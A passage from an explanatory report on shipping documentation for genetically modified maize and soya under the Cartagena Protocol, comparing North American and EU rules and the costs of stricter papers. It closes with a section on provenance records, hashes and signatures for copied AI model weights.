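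The decision is much weaker on sharing the developers' knowledge, which every event-specific test relies on. It "encourages" developers to share detection methods for newly developed organisms, "as appropriate". A company can decline without breaking any rule of the Protocol. A country can make the method a condition of approval, as Brazil's practice suggests, but this does not help with an unapproved event whose developer has never applied for approval.

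The Parties also softened their description of the problem. The Secretariat's draft of February 2024 recognised that newly developed and unauthorised organisms "pose challenges". In the scientific advisers' version, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the words "and unauthorized" were in square brackets, which meant governments had not agreed on them. In the final version of the sentence, the Parties left out both kinds and acknowledged only that detecting modified organisms "may pose challenges". Elsewhere in the decision, they refer to unauthorised organisms and invite countries to share their experience of finding them.

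There may be little experience to share. When the Secretariat asked for information before the Cali meeting, it received five replies, from Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Thailand and a network of gene-drive researchers. The laboratory network had grown to 204 members by early 2024, and almost all Parties had trained some laboratory staff, but about half of those Parties said they needed more training. The Parties asked for a compilation of new technical material in time for the Yerevan meeting in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity Secretariat's list of scientific topics from that conference does not include detection.

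## Two regional versions: North America and the European Union

The Protocol leaves many details of shipping papers to national law and agreements between governments, so what a buyer learns about a cargo depends on its destination. Under a 2003 arrangement, American maize can enter Mexico with a one-sentence warning and no event codes. The European Union (EU) requires importers of the same grain to pass on a code for every approved event in it and to keep records of who sold it to whom.

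### The arrangement between Mexico, Canada and the United States

In October 2003, a few weeks after the Protocol entered into force, agriculture officials from the United States, Canada and Mexico signed *Documentation Requirements for Living Modified Organisms*, an arrangement on documents for commodity shipments. Only Mexico had joined the Protocol. The arrangement's stated aim was to meet the treaty's objectives "without unnecessarily disrupting commodity trade". The three governments agreed among themselves on what Article 18 required, before the Protocol's Parties had held their first meeting.

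Under the basic duty, an exporter writes "may contain" on the commercial invoice whenever the exporting country has authorised or sells a modified variety of the species in the cargo. Almost any American maize cargo therefore needs the phrase, whatever it actually contains. The invoice also states that the grain is for food, feed or processing and not for release into the environment. It must name the last exporter before the border and the first importer after it as contacts, but it doesn't have to list any events.

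An exporter may leave the phrase off if the exporting country has no modified variety of that species in commerce, or if the cargo is a "non-LMO shipment". For the second exception, the buyer and seller must define the cargo that way in their contract, at least 95 percent of it must be unmodified, and the definition must not conflict with the importing country's rules. The unintended presence of modified organisms in such a cargo does not trigger the requirement to use the phrase.

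A Mexican buyer of American maize therefore learns more when the "may contain" statement is missing than when it is present. If it is missing and the exporter has followed the rules, at least 95 percent of the maize is unmodified.

The remaining 5 percent is a lot of grain in a country where people may plant what they buy as food. A 20-kilogram sack of maize holds about 68,000 kernels, based on GIPSA's figures for kernel weight, so about 3,400 of them could be modified without any notice in the shipping documents.

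The legal basis is Article 24 of the Protocol, which lets Parties make arrangements with non-Parties. The three governments also state in the text that it meets the requirements of Article 14, in case the United States or Canada joined later. That claim is weaker, because Article 14 does not allow an arrangement to lower the level of protection, and Article 18 has no exception for cargoes with up to 5 percent modified grain. The governments could reply that Article 18 sets no threshold and so leaves room for one.

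It is unclear whether the arrangement still applies. It was to run for two years, until October 2005, and could continue only if all three governments agreed. Chetaille still described Mexico as a signatory with commitments to its neighbours in March 2006, when it resisted stricter paperwork in Curitiba. This suggests that the arrangement was extended, but does not prove it. Whether it still applies makes little difference to what the treaty requires for American maize, because the Curitiba decision exempts trade with non-Parties from the detailed statement. Mexico can set stricter import rules in either case, since the arrangement does not affect its import decisions.

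Exporting countries hoped to sign more such deals. Third World Network describes two meetings that produced a model arrangement for exporters to offer importing countries. It covered who provides the shipping documents and how to treat the unintended presence of modified organisms. A small importer would have negotiated such a deal alone, without the African and European delegations that had pressed for event codes at the Protocol's own meetings.

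### How the European Union passes codes along the chain

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003) applies to every "operator", meaning any business that puts a modified product on the EU market or receives one. At the first sale, the seller must tell the buyer in writing that the product contains genetically modified organisms (GMOs, the EU's term) and give their unique identifiers. Each later seller must give its buyer the same information. For five years after each transaction, businesses must be able to identify the supplier and the customer involved. If an event turns out to be harmful, officials can use these records to trace and withdraw the grain.

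A seller of mixed grain may not know which events are in a particular truckload. If the grain is only for food, feed or processing, the seller may instead declare that use and list the identifiers of all the GMOs that went into the mixture. Suppose an importer fills a silo from three ships carrying events A, B and C. A truck leaving the silo might hold only A and B, but the importer can list all three. The importer must still state that the product contains GMOs.

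This mixture declaration resembles the "may contain" list that the Parties adopted in Curitiba, and the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2006) describes the two as consistent. But the Commission's 2008 report of the same title includes labels stating that a product "may" contain GMOs among its examples of mislabelling. An exporter's "may contain" declaration can therefore satisfy the Protocol and still leave the European importer having to write "contains".

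Once a mill has turned modified maize into starch or oil, the seller still has to state which ingredients come from GMOs but no longer has to give the codes that name the events. This disclosure is required even for refined oil in which no modified DNA remains. The rule does not cover products from animals fed on GMOs, such as milk from cows that ate modified maize. Campaign groups told the Commission that this exemption was a loophole.

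#### The 0.9 percent threshold

A business does not have to track or label approved modified material at levels up to 0.9 percent if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. A low test result alone is therefore not enough, and according to the European Commission, businesses usually have to show that they tried to keep modified material out, with certificates for the grain they bought, separate storage or clean production lines. A few governments required a label even below 0.9 percent if the original material had carried one, because they did not consider its presence accidental.

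Governments also disagreed about what the percentage measures. The Commission recommended measuring copies of modified DNA as a percentage of all copies of the plant's genome, but some governments asked laboratories for a percentage by weight. As a simplified example, suppose that 1.6 percent of the kernels in a cargo are modified and that each carries the inserted gene on only one of its two sets of chromosomes. The cargo is well over the threshold by weight, but it passes by DNA because only about 0.8 percent of the genome copies are modified.

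The threshold does not cover events that the EU has never approved, and food with any detectable trace of one is illegal. For feed, an EU regulation of 2011 set a working limit of 0.1 percent, close to the lowest share that laboratories can measure consistently. This limit applies to certain events that a country outside the EU has approved and that are awaiting an EU decision, and to some whose EU approval has expired.

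#### Exports from the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) covers grain exported from the EU. An exporter must state that the cargo contains GMOs, give any existing codes and a contact point, and declare that the grain is for food, feed or processing and not for release. For mixtures, the regulation replaces its own code requirement with a reference to the EU's traceability rules.

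These duties apply even if the buyer's country is not a party to the Protocol. The exporter may not ship an event unless the EU has authorised it or the authorities in the destination country have expressly agreed. This is stricter than the Protocol, but it affected little maize when the rules were new. In 2006 the EU grew only one modified crop, MON810 maize, on about 60,000 hectares, and the Commission reported that very little of the harvest, if any, left the EU.

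### One cargo, two ports

Suppose a ship loads 60,000 tons of ordinary mixed maize in New Orleans. The grain includes two events, MON810 and NK603, both approved in the United States, Mexico and the EU.

If the ship goes to Veracruz and the arrangement applies, the American exporter writes "may contain" on the invoice and the Mexican importer files it. The arrangement does not require the importer to pass anything on to the mill. Because nobody has sold this maize as a "non-LMO shipment", the invoice is the same whether the modified share of the maize is 0.5, 3 or 6 percent.

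If the ship goes to Rotterdam, the duty falls on the European importer, who has to get the codes from the exporter, usually as a condition of the contract. The importer could then give a feed mill this statement:

> This product **contains** genetically modified organisms. It is for use only as food or feed, or for processing.
>
> Organisms used in the mixture: MON-ØØ81Ø-6; MON-ØØ6Ø3-6.

The statement is the same whether 3 or 6 percent of the shipment is modified maize. At 0.5 percent, the importer might hope to use the exemption for traces, but would struggle to show that the traces were accidental, because nobody along the route tried to keep modified maize out.

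The modified share matters more if the exporter has kept the maize separate and sold it as unmodified:

| Modified share | Veracruz | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (300 tons) | No statement | No statement, if the importer can show that the traces are accidental or unavoidable |
| 3% (1,800 tons) | No statement | "Contains", with both event codes |
| 6% (3,600 tons) | "May contain", without event codes | "Contains", with both event codes |

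The two systems differ most when 3 percent of the cargo is modified maize. The Mexican buyer gets no notice of those 1,800 tons, while the European buyer gets a firm statement and two events to test for. The European papers still don't give the share, so a cargo with 60 percent modified maize could arrive with the same papers as one with 3 percent. Because traces below 0.9 percent need no papers, some governments told the Commission that European buyers could not be sure of getting feed entirely free of GMOs.

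If the maize also contained 0.5 percent of an unapproved third event, it would be illegal as food in Rotterdam and over the limit for feed. The Veracruz invoice would stay the same because it lists no events, although Mexico could still reject the cargo under its own law.

### Evidence from enforcement

The North American text provides for no inspections, penalties or reports. It also requires no test to show that a cargo has reached 95 percent, so a buyer who doubts the figure has to rely on the contract. To find out how often exporters followed the arrangement, an official would have to start with the invoices in importers' files.

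The European Union requires its member states to inspect businesses, test samples and punish violations. It also provides for a central register of DNA sequences and reference materials for approved events, which helps official laboratories design their tests. Most of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from the Commission's reports of 2006 and 2008, which are surveys of governments and industry, not audits.

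American exporters had argued that soya from their system was too thoroughly mixed for anyone to supply the required information. The European Commission found this "somewhat surprising", because European feed companies and officials reported that soya shipments arrived with the correct information. Monsanto's Roundup Ready accounted for most of the modified soya in the Americas and was the only type the EU had approved, so exporters could supply the correct information by copying the same code onto almost every invoice. This does not show that they can list the right events for American maize, which had more of them.

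Even for bulk cargoes, codes were sometimes missing. Most of the 23 governments that answered the Commission's questions in 2008 reported no serious problems, but officials in some countries mainly checked papers because sampling was expensive. Many governments complained that the recommended method required too many samples, especially on ships carrying more than 500 tonnes, a threshold less than a hundredth the size of the maize cargo above. One government reported that few businesses kept their records for the full five years.

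Most of the violations that governments found involved missing labels or poor traceability procedures. The Commission noted "no serious patterns of infringement", but this is weak evidence of compliance, since officials who check only documents will rarely discover a false one. They have little choice but to rely on documents for refined oil, which often contains no modified DNA for a laboratory to detect. An overseas trade association argued that the rule for oil was therefore open to fraud.

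Exporters also called the 0.9 percent threshold arbitrary, and the American government saw the rules as a barrier to trade. The Commission replied that consumer demand, feed prices and different approval dates had affected trade far more than the rules had. The Commission has the better argument on feed, because European farmers kept buying modified soya despite the paperwork. But the exporters have a point on food, since European food companies had stopped using American soybean oil to avoid labelling it, even if consumers' dislike of GMOs was the underlying reason.

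Supporters of the North American arrangement could say that it avoids these disputes because it requires only what an ordinary grain elevator can supply. Chetaille objects that it requires very little compared with the rules the Parties were planning. Both are right, and the choice between the systems depends on whether the buyer has a use for the event codes. A Mexican feed mill that accepts every approved event may not need them, but an official who has to keep one event out of the country does.

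### Gene-edited plants and the new EU law

The EU has since decided to remove some plants from its record chain. On 17 June 2026 it adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*. The law covers plants with targeted changes to their own DNA, or with DNA added from plants that breeders could cross them with, and divides them into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A developer may delete any number of DNA letters at a chosen place, but may replace or insert no more than 20, unless the new sequence comes from the breeders' own gene pool and meets further conditions. The rules also set limits on the number of changes, including a maximum of 20 per copy of the genome. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide can't qualify, however small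 the change.

Every other plant covered by the law belongs to category 2 and remains subject to the existing GMO rules on approval, tracing and labelling. Developers must normally supply a test that identifies the plant. If they show that such a test is not feasible, regulators may relax the requirements for it, but the papers must still carry the code.

Category 1 plants are exempt from the GMO rules. The developer needs an official declaration that the plant qualifies, and the Commission will list the plant in a public database with an identification number. Bags of seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and that number, but this requirement covers only seed and other material for growing plants. A farmer who buys labelled maize seed can sell the harvest to a grain elevator without disclosing the gene editing, and the elevator can mix it with any other maize.

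Food companies that want to avoid these plants will therefore need contracts that cover the supply chain from the seed onward. Organic farmers are not allowed to use the plants, although accidental traces will not break the organic rules.

Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe objected that the plants would have "no labelling or traceability requirements whatsoever", as quoted in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). This is true of grain and food but not of seed. The European Parliament expects the law to give farmers easier access to plants that resist pests and a changing climate, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

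The law's preamble gives two reasons for treating category 1 plants like conventional ones: their risks are comparable, and laboratories can't always tell an edit from a natural mutation. The second reason would not be enough by itself, because the EU has required papers for refined soybean oil since April 2004 even though laboratories often can't test it. The case for dropping the papers therefore rests mainly on risk. Someone who wants to avoid gene-edited food for reasons other than risk loses information that only records could have provided.

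Imports will be hard to police. A gene-edited American maize will need an EU declaration before it can be sold there as a category 1 plant. But once it has been mixed into a bulk cargo, it doesn't have to be named in the shipping papers, and a laboratory may be unable to show that it was edited. Officials could therefore miss a variety that has no declaration.

According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules on how developers prove that a plant qualifies. It collected comments until 28 September 2026 and scheduled a conference on the law for 3 December.

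From 2028, the exemption will also cover the EU's export papers, so a European exporter will be able to ship category 1 maize without declaring it as modified. But the Protocol's definition of a modified organism has not changed, so an importing country could still decide that the maize falls under it and require papers that the exporter no longer has to keep under EU rules.

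## What stricter papers would cost, and who would pay

Since 1999, exporters have argued that an exact list of events on every grain cargo would cost too much. That cost combines several expenses of very different sizes. Somebody has to write the list, and may first have to test the cargo to learn what belongs on it. A seller who wants a short list may have to keep crops separate, starting at the farm. If the papers are wrong, the ship may wait in port or the seller may have to find another buyer.

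### Lists and laboratory bills

Writing a list costs little if the exporter may include every event that could be in the cargo. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, an economist at the University of Missouri, concludes in *Cartagena Protocol* (2006) that exporters could do this with only "modest operational changes and compliance costs". He also warned that stricter rules could be very expensive, which makes his conclusion about this one more credible. The rule he assessed is close to the "may contain" rule that the Parties had adopted in Curitiba a few months earlier.

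Requiring the word "contains" for every cargo raises the cost, because exporters of mixed grain then have to test their cargoes. Kalaitzandonakes used customs data to estimate that the United States and Argentina shipped 3,575 maize cargoes a year that might need testing. He then applied laboratories' list prices to two sampling plans. In one, a laboratory tests a single combined sample from each ship. In the other, it tests 20 samples, the minimum in draft European guidelines for lots of more than 500 tonnes.

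| What the laboratory finds out | One sample per ship | 20 samples per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cargo contains modified maize | $0.9 million a year ($262 per ship) | $18.7 million a year ($5,240 per ship) |
| Which events it contains | $2.3 million ($655) | $46.9 million ($13,107) |
| How much of each event it contains | $4.4 million ($1,219) | $87.1 million ($24,374) |

The figures per ship are the yearly totals divided by 3,575 ships. One sentence in the article mistakenly gives the totals for single samples as the cost of testing "one cargo". The article's average cargo was 25,000 tonnes, so even the most expensive tests cost slightly less than a dollar per tonne.

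The sampling plan affects the cost of testing far more than the choice between "contains" and a more detailed statement. Naming the events costs two and a half times as much as detecting modified maize, while testing 20 samples costs twenty times as much as testing one. The Parties spent years on the wording and never agreed on a sampling plan.

Exporters would have to pay laboratory fees, which would grow with the number of events, as well as store samples and deal with laboratories and regulators. Repeated tests would add to the cost. Global Farmer Network's *International regulations and impacts on trade* summarises two 2006 briefs from the International Food and Agricultural Trade Policy Council (IPC), a policy group in Washington. If Brazilian exporters tested maize at each of five transfers on the way to the ship, identifying three events would cost 2.24 percent of the export value.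 China, which could test once at the port, would pay 0.63 percent of the import value.

### Keeping crops apart

Silveira and Borges, in *Economic Evalutation of the Impact of Implementing the Biosafety Protocol*, estimated the cost of separating and certifying Brazilian soya. On the route from Rondonópolis, deep in the interior, to the port of Paranaguá, it would add 45.1 reais per tonne, or 8.6 percent of the price. Transport accounts for 30.5 reais of this, storage for 13.4 and testing for 1.2. On the route from Passo Fundo to the port of Rio Grande, in the far south, the only extra cost would be the 1.2 reais for testing, about 0.2 percent of the price.

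Distance and storage explain the difference. Soya from the interior often travels more than 1,000 kilometres and changes vehicles three or more times. It may pass through stores that hold 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes, where a small separate lot is hard to accommodate. A separate lot also loses some of the large savings from bulk handling. Kalaitzandonakes reports that in bulk trade, barges cost a fifteenth as much as trucks, and storage at a port elevator costs a fifth as much as at a local one.

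An exporter can comply with a "contains" rule without separation, by testing a mixed cargo and listing the modified organisms the laboratory finds. Separation becomes necessary only if the buyer refuses some of those organisms, or if the exporter wants to know what the cargo contains before loading it. Estimates that add the full cost of separation to the cost of stricter papers therefore describe a more demanding system than the rule requires.

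### Ships that wait

Delay can cost much more than testing. When Kalaitzandonakes wrote, laboratory results took five to seven days, and each extra day in port added $25,000 to $30,000 to the freight bill. Waiting for results would therefore add $125,000 to $210,000, at least five times the cost of the most expensive tests in the table. Some of this delay is avoidable if the importer accepts a sample that inspectors seal during loading, because a laboratory can test it while the ship is at sea.

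A second test on arrival may disagree with the first. Suppose one event makes up 0.05 percent of the kernels in a well-mixed cargo, and a laboratory at each port tests 3,000 kernels without error. Each laboratory has about a 78 percent chance of detecting the event. There is a 17 percent chance that the exporter's laboratory misses it and the importer's finds it, and the same chance of the reverse. The exporter can include the event on a "may contain" list without having found it. Under a strict "contains" rule, either disagreement could put the papers in doubt.

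Kalaitzandonakes thought diverting a ship could cost millions of dollars. About 10,000 ships a year carried maize and soya, so if 1 percent had to divert at $1 million each, the total would be $100 million. That is more than his highest estimate of the laboratory bill for maize, but he gave no evidence of how often ships would have to divert.

Some of these losses would occur without stricter papers, because countries approve events at different times, as with Viptera maize in China. An accurate list might prevent some losses by showing, before the ship sails, that the cargo contains an event the importing country hasn't approved.

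### The cost per tonne of a small cargo

The sample needed to test a well-mixed cargo hardly depends on the cargo's size, so the total cost of testing is nearly fixed and smaller cargoes cost more per tonne to test. The table below uses Kalaitzandonakes' figures to show the cost per tonne of identifying events for a 50,000-tonne ship, a 500-tonne consignment and the average American maize cargo to three countries.

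| Cargo | Tonnes | One sample ($655) | 20 samples ($13,107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship | 50,000 | $0.01 per tonne | $0.26 per tonne |
| Average cargo to Egypt | 49,338 | $0.01 | $0.27 |
| Average cargo to Nicaragua | 4,774 | $0.14 | $2.75 |
| Average cargo to Suriname | 1,975 | $0.33 | $6.64 |
| Small consignment | 500 | $1.31 | $26.21 |

If the maize is worth $150 per tonne, 20 samples add less than 0.2 percent to the price of grain on the large ship and about 17 percent to the price of the small consignment. The small buyer could ask for fewer samples, but the result would be less reliable. A trader who drives one 25-tonne truck across a border would pay about $26 per tonne for one sample.

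Small importers could reduce the cost by sharing a ship or accepting each other's test results. Otherwise, the countries that asked for detailed papers because they had few laboratories would pay the most per tonne for them.

### What the trade models found

Economists have also tried to estimate how these costs would change prices and trade. In *Assessing the Implementation Effects of the Biosafety Protocol's Proposed Stringent Information Requirements*, Gruère and Rosegrant (2008) studied the 21 Pacific Rim economies in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation. They assumed that every shipment containing modified organisms would need a precise list of events. They found significant costs for importers and for Parties that adopted new modified crops, and called the benefits "largely debatable".

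*Will the Biosafety Protocol hinder or protect the developing world* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, including Kalaitzandonakes, 2008) examined China. An earlier paper by the same team, whose results Silveira and Borges reproduce, used a model of world trade to project prices in 2010. The projected world price of maize rose by 0.31 percent under "may contain", 0.56 percent if exporters had to identify the events and 1.07 percent if they also had to measure them. For soya the increases were 0.07, 0.10 and 0.11 percent.

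The dispute between exporters and importers was about the difference between the first two figures. Requiring exporters to identify the events adds only 0.25 percentage points to the price of maize and 0.03 to the price of soya. *Hindering Trade or Protecting the Developing World*, a working paper on the same question, estimates the effects at tens of millions of dollars for each crop but calls them small in percentage terms. The effects were smaller still in China, which had already paid for a testing system, while a country without one would have to build it.

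Bouët, Gruère and Leroy (2011) estimated much larger losses in *The Price and Trade Effects of Strict Information Requirements*, a study from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). They modelled maize trade among 80 countries and soya trade among 53, using data from 1995 to 2005. To represent a compulsory "contains" rule, they added $1.50, $6.50 or $13 per tonne to the cost of shipping from countries that grew modified crops to Parties. In some runs they also added up to $9 per tonne to exports from Parties that grew modified crops to countries outside the Protocol.

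Even at the lowest charge, the United States sent about 2 million tonnes less maize to Japan, a Party, and more to Morocco and Chile, which were then outside the Protocol. At the highest charge, the world lost up to $1.036 billion a year on maize and $716 million on soya, counting gains and losses to consumers and producers as well as tax revenue.

These totals follow almost directly from the assumed charge. Kalaitzandonakes gives world imports of about 85 million tonnes of maize and 57 million tonnes of soya. At $13 per tonne, the charges would be $1.1 billion and $742 million, close to the model's results. At $1.50 per tonne, they would be only $127 million and $86 million.

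The main question is therefore whether $13 a tonne is realistic. On a 25,000-tonne ship it comes to $325,000, more than thirteen times Kalaitzandonakes' highest laboratory bill. Such a charge is plausible for a small cargo tested at both ends, or for a ship that waits in port for a week or more, but not as a routine charge on large cargoes to Japan. Bouët and colleagues describe the higher charges as a possible upper end and say the lower costs found for China appear more precise. Their model also charges every affected tonne the same amount, so it leaves out the disadvantage of small cargoes.

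The estimates are not independent of each other. Bouët and colleagues took their charges from Gruère and Rosegrant, who drew the higher ones partly from Kalaitzandonakes. The US government, which had an interest in the issue, also provided some of the funding. Its Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for the IFPRI model through the institute's Program for Biosafety Systems, and the same programme is listed for Gruère and Rosegrant's *Assessing the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety’s proposed information requirements in APEC*. CropLife International, which represents biotechnology companies, helped fund a separate set of IPC papers, on differences in approval dates, according to The Hagstrom Report's *IPC publishes paper on biotech regulations*. This does not establish who paid for the briefs on Brazil and China. The funding is a reason to look closely at which rule and which charge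 the researchers chose, though it does not make the arithmetic wrong.

### Exporters, importers and consumers

Kalaitzandonakes expected importers to pay. Most large exporters grow modified crops and would face similar costs, so they could raise their prices together. Silveira and Borges argue that countries exporting to China would bear the entire cost. Their table does not support this, because it shows prices rising in China as well as falling in North and South America.

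Bouët and colleagues' results suggest that both sides would pay. At the highest charge, maize prices fell by 6.3 percent on average for producers in exporting countries such as the United States, and rose by 7.9 percent for buyers in Parties that grew no modified maize. Farmers in those Parties gained from the higher prices. The net effect on a country depended on how much maize it bought and grew, as these results for the highest charge show:

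| Country | Maize consumers | Maize producers | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | −$16.9 million | +$15.0 million | −$1.9 million |
| Nigeria | −$31.8 million | 0 | −$31.8 million |
| South Africa | −$50.3 million | −$43.1 million | −$93.4 million |
| Uganda | −$5.2 million | +$17.2 million | +$12.0 million |

South Africa did worst of the four because it grew modified maize and belonged to the Protocol. Bouët and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated gains for farmers in Kenya and Uganda may be too high, because many small farmers sell little or nothing. People in cities would pay the higher prices immediately.

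The model does not put a value on the information. If a list helped officials keep an unapproved event out of the country, these figures would not include that benefit. They estimate what the rule might cost, but they cannot show whether it would be worth the money.

### The reply from importers and campaign groups

Importing countries replied that vague papers leave them with the cost of testing. Garton and colleagues report that in Curitiba, African governments wanted the documentation rules to cover accidental traces so that exporters would have to do the testing. If Kalaitzandonakes is right about prices, African buyers would still have paid for much of that testing. But they would not have needed to build a laboratory and train its staff first, and one test at an export elevator could serve several buyers. The saving would be smaller if importers distrusted the results and repeated every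 test.

Campaign groups also argued that the trade already knew how to keep crops apart. Mayet cites a survey of 1,194 American grain elevators in which nearly 24 percent required farmers to separate modified maize and over 12 percent offered premiums for unmodified varieties. She adds that South African food companies were separating individual events, and that exporters were unwilling to do for other countries what they already did for those with strict rules.

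The premiums suggest that separation is profitable in some places but not others. Global Farmer Network's summary puts the cost of full identity preservation in Brazil at 5 to 9 percent of the crops' export value in 2004, and the premium for soya free of modified organisms at 4 to 7 percent of the export price. On Silveira and Borges' figures, a seller near the port of Rio Grande would make money at any premium in that range, but a seller sending soya from Rondonópolis to Paranaguá would lose money even at 7 percent.

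Buyers also pay those premiums for grain without modified material. A feed mill that accepts every approved event has little reason to pay more for modified soya with an accurate list of the events it contains. Mayet's examples therefore show that grain can be separated when a buyer or a company with royalties to collect will pay for it, but not that exporters could separate all their grain at the same cost.

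### The rule that the estimates priced

Most of the large estimates are for a stricter rule than the one the Parties adopted. Kalaitzandonakes' estimate of laboratory costs, Gruère and Rosegrant's study and the IFPRI model all concern a general requirement to establish what each cargo contains. The Curitiba decision does not require testing mixed grain for this. Global Farmer Network told its readers that by 2012 the papers would have to identify and quantify the modified organisms, which goes well beyond the decision.

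None of these studies measured what exporters paid under the Curitiba rule. Bouët and colleagues wrote five years after the decision, but they used older trade data and treated "may contain" as a baseline with no extra cost. A better test would compare Brazilian exporters' testing, storage and freight bills before and after 2006 with those of Argentine exporters, whose government had not joined the Protocol.

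## Records that travel with copied AI model weights

Someone who shares a model's weights keeps the original, unlike an exporter who sells a cargo of maize, and can share it again at almost no cost. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026). Anyone with an account can upload a model, whether they trained it themselves, altered someone else's or just renamed one. The uploader usually decides whether to include a record of the model's origin.

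### How people copy and change weights

The simplest way to copy a model is to download it and upload the same files again. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study on saving storage space, found about 1.18 million exact duplicates among 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face. Roughly a third of the repositories, each of which holds one model's files, contained at least one duplicate.

Further training, or fine-tuning, slightly adjusts the existing weights to fit new examples, such as legal questions. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights from Llama 2, a model from Meta, and Nous-Hermes, a model that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The cosine similarity was 0.9998, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional. Another kind of fine-tuning takes less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter,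 which contains none of the original weights but doesn't work without them.

Merging combines models of the same structure, usually by some form of averaging. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in another, a merge that takes 70 percent from the first and 30 percent from the second sets it to 0.26, and the merged model keeps only that blended value. Monarch-7B, for example, combines three models in proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent.

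Quantisation and pruning compress a model but leave much of the original in place. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, which can shrink the file for a model of 7 billion weights from roughly 15 gigabytes to between 4 and 5. Pruning removes some weights or sets them to zero.

Distillation does not preserve records that travel with a model's weights. A developer collects the model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them, which passes on the behaviour without the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models as descendants of the original weights, but groups distilled models with those trained independently.

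### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters whether the file holds one word or 15 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same code, and two different files have practically no chance of sharing one. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

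A hash can therefore identify an exact copy, even under a new name, but not an altered one. *TensorDex* (2026) explains that after a single byte changes, the hash no longer shows what the file still shares with its earlier version. A finer method is to hash each tensor, or block of weights, separately, which *ZipLLM* does to find layers that a fine-tuned model shares with its parent. This works if the training left some layers untouched, but not if it changed all of them slightly.

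A hash also doesn't show who published a file. To show that, the publisher adds a digital signature made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, has a project for signing models, which staff from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped to lead. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version that April. According to OpenSSF, the signature file lists all the model's files with a hash for each, and one signature covers the whole list.

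Publishers who don't want to manage their own keys can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing online account. To check a model, a user enters the identity they expect the signer to have, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The service also records each signing in a public log, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against the log. The project's instructions on PyPI, a site for sharing software, advise publishers to watch the log for their own identity, because an unexpected entry could mean somebody else is signing in their name.

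A valid signature shows that the holder of a key or account approved these exact files, but not that they trained the model. Someone who downloads a model and signs the copy under their own name also gets a valid signature.

### Declared parents and bills of materials

Hugging Face has a field called base_model, where an uploader can name the model they started from and indicate how they changed it. The field is optional, and nobody verifies the entry.

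Software companies already use bills of materials to list a program's components. The developers of SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for these lists, have begun adding fields for AI. An AI bill of materials can record a model's parent, training datasets, licence and known limitations in a form that other software can read.

Most of this information has to come from the uploader. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) studied a tool from OWASP, a software security group, that generates a bill of materials from the information on a model's Hugging Face page. If the uploader didn't name the parent model there, the tool can't add it.

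AIBoMGen, which Erfan and colleagues also describe, creates the record earlier, producing a signed bill of materials during training with details of the datasets and computing environment. This makes the model's history harder to rewrite later, but only if the developer chooses to run the tool. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly aims for "tamper-proof" records of a model's metadata. A signature protects such a record from later changes even if the record was false when signed.

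### A signed model, fine-tuned and uploaded again

Suppose a company called Alder publishes a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. Alder signs the list of files. Priya, a lawyer, downloads the model, fine-tunes it on contracts and uploads the result as ContractHelper. Of the three files, she has changed only the weights.

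| Check on ContractHelper | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Differs from Alder's |
| Hashes of the configuration and tokenizer files | Match Alder's |
| Alder's signature | Fails, because a file on the signed list has changed |
| Priya's signature, if she adds one | Passes, and identifies Priya |
| Declared base model | Alder's model, if Priya fills in the field |
| Bill of materials | Repeats what Priya declared |

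Alder's signature still verifies any exact copy of its model. For ContractHelper, the failed check shows only that the files differ from the ones Alder signed. A user would get the same result from a damaged download, or from an unrelated model whose developer had borrowed Alder's tokenizer. If Priya leaves Alder's signature out of her upload, users will have no signature to check and so won't see a failure.

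Priya could preserve the link by including Alder's signed list and adding her own signed statement that she trained ContractHelper from the weights with that hash. A user could then confirm that Alder published the parent weights and that Priya names them as the parent. To check that she actually trained ContractHelper from those weights, the user would still have to take her word or run a provenance test, which compares the two sets of weights directly.

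A model's history stays complete only if each later user declares the parent models. If Omar merges ContractHelper with two other models and declares only the other two, Alder disappears from the history although its weights are still part of the merged file. Long chains lose information even when most people are careful. If each uploader independently names the parent 80 percent of the time, a model four steps from the original has a complete history only about 41 percent of the time.

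### How complete the declarations are

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the public records of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models in August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Only 29.6 percent of the records listed a base model, and 7.1 percent listed any training datasets. Bin Adil and Aamir cite another study that found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of models.

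Some developers trained their models from scratch and had no parent to declare, so it would be wrong to conclude that 70 percent of uploaders concealed something. The share of derived models with a declared parent would be more useful, but nobody can calculate it from declarations alone. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that uploaders frequently leave the parent out.

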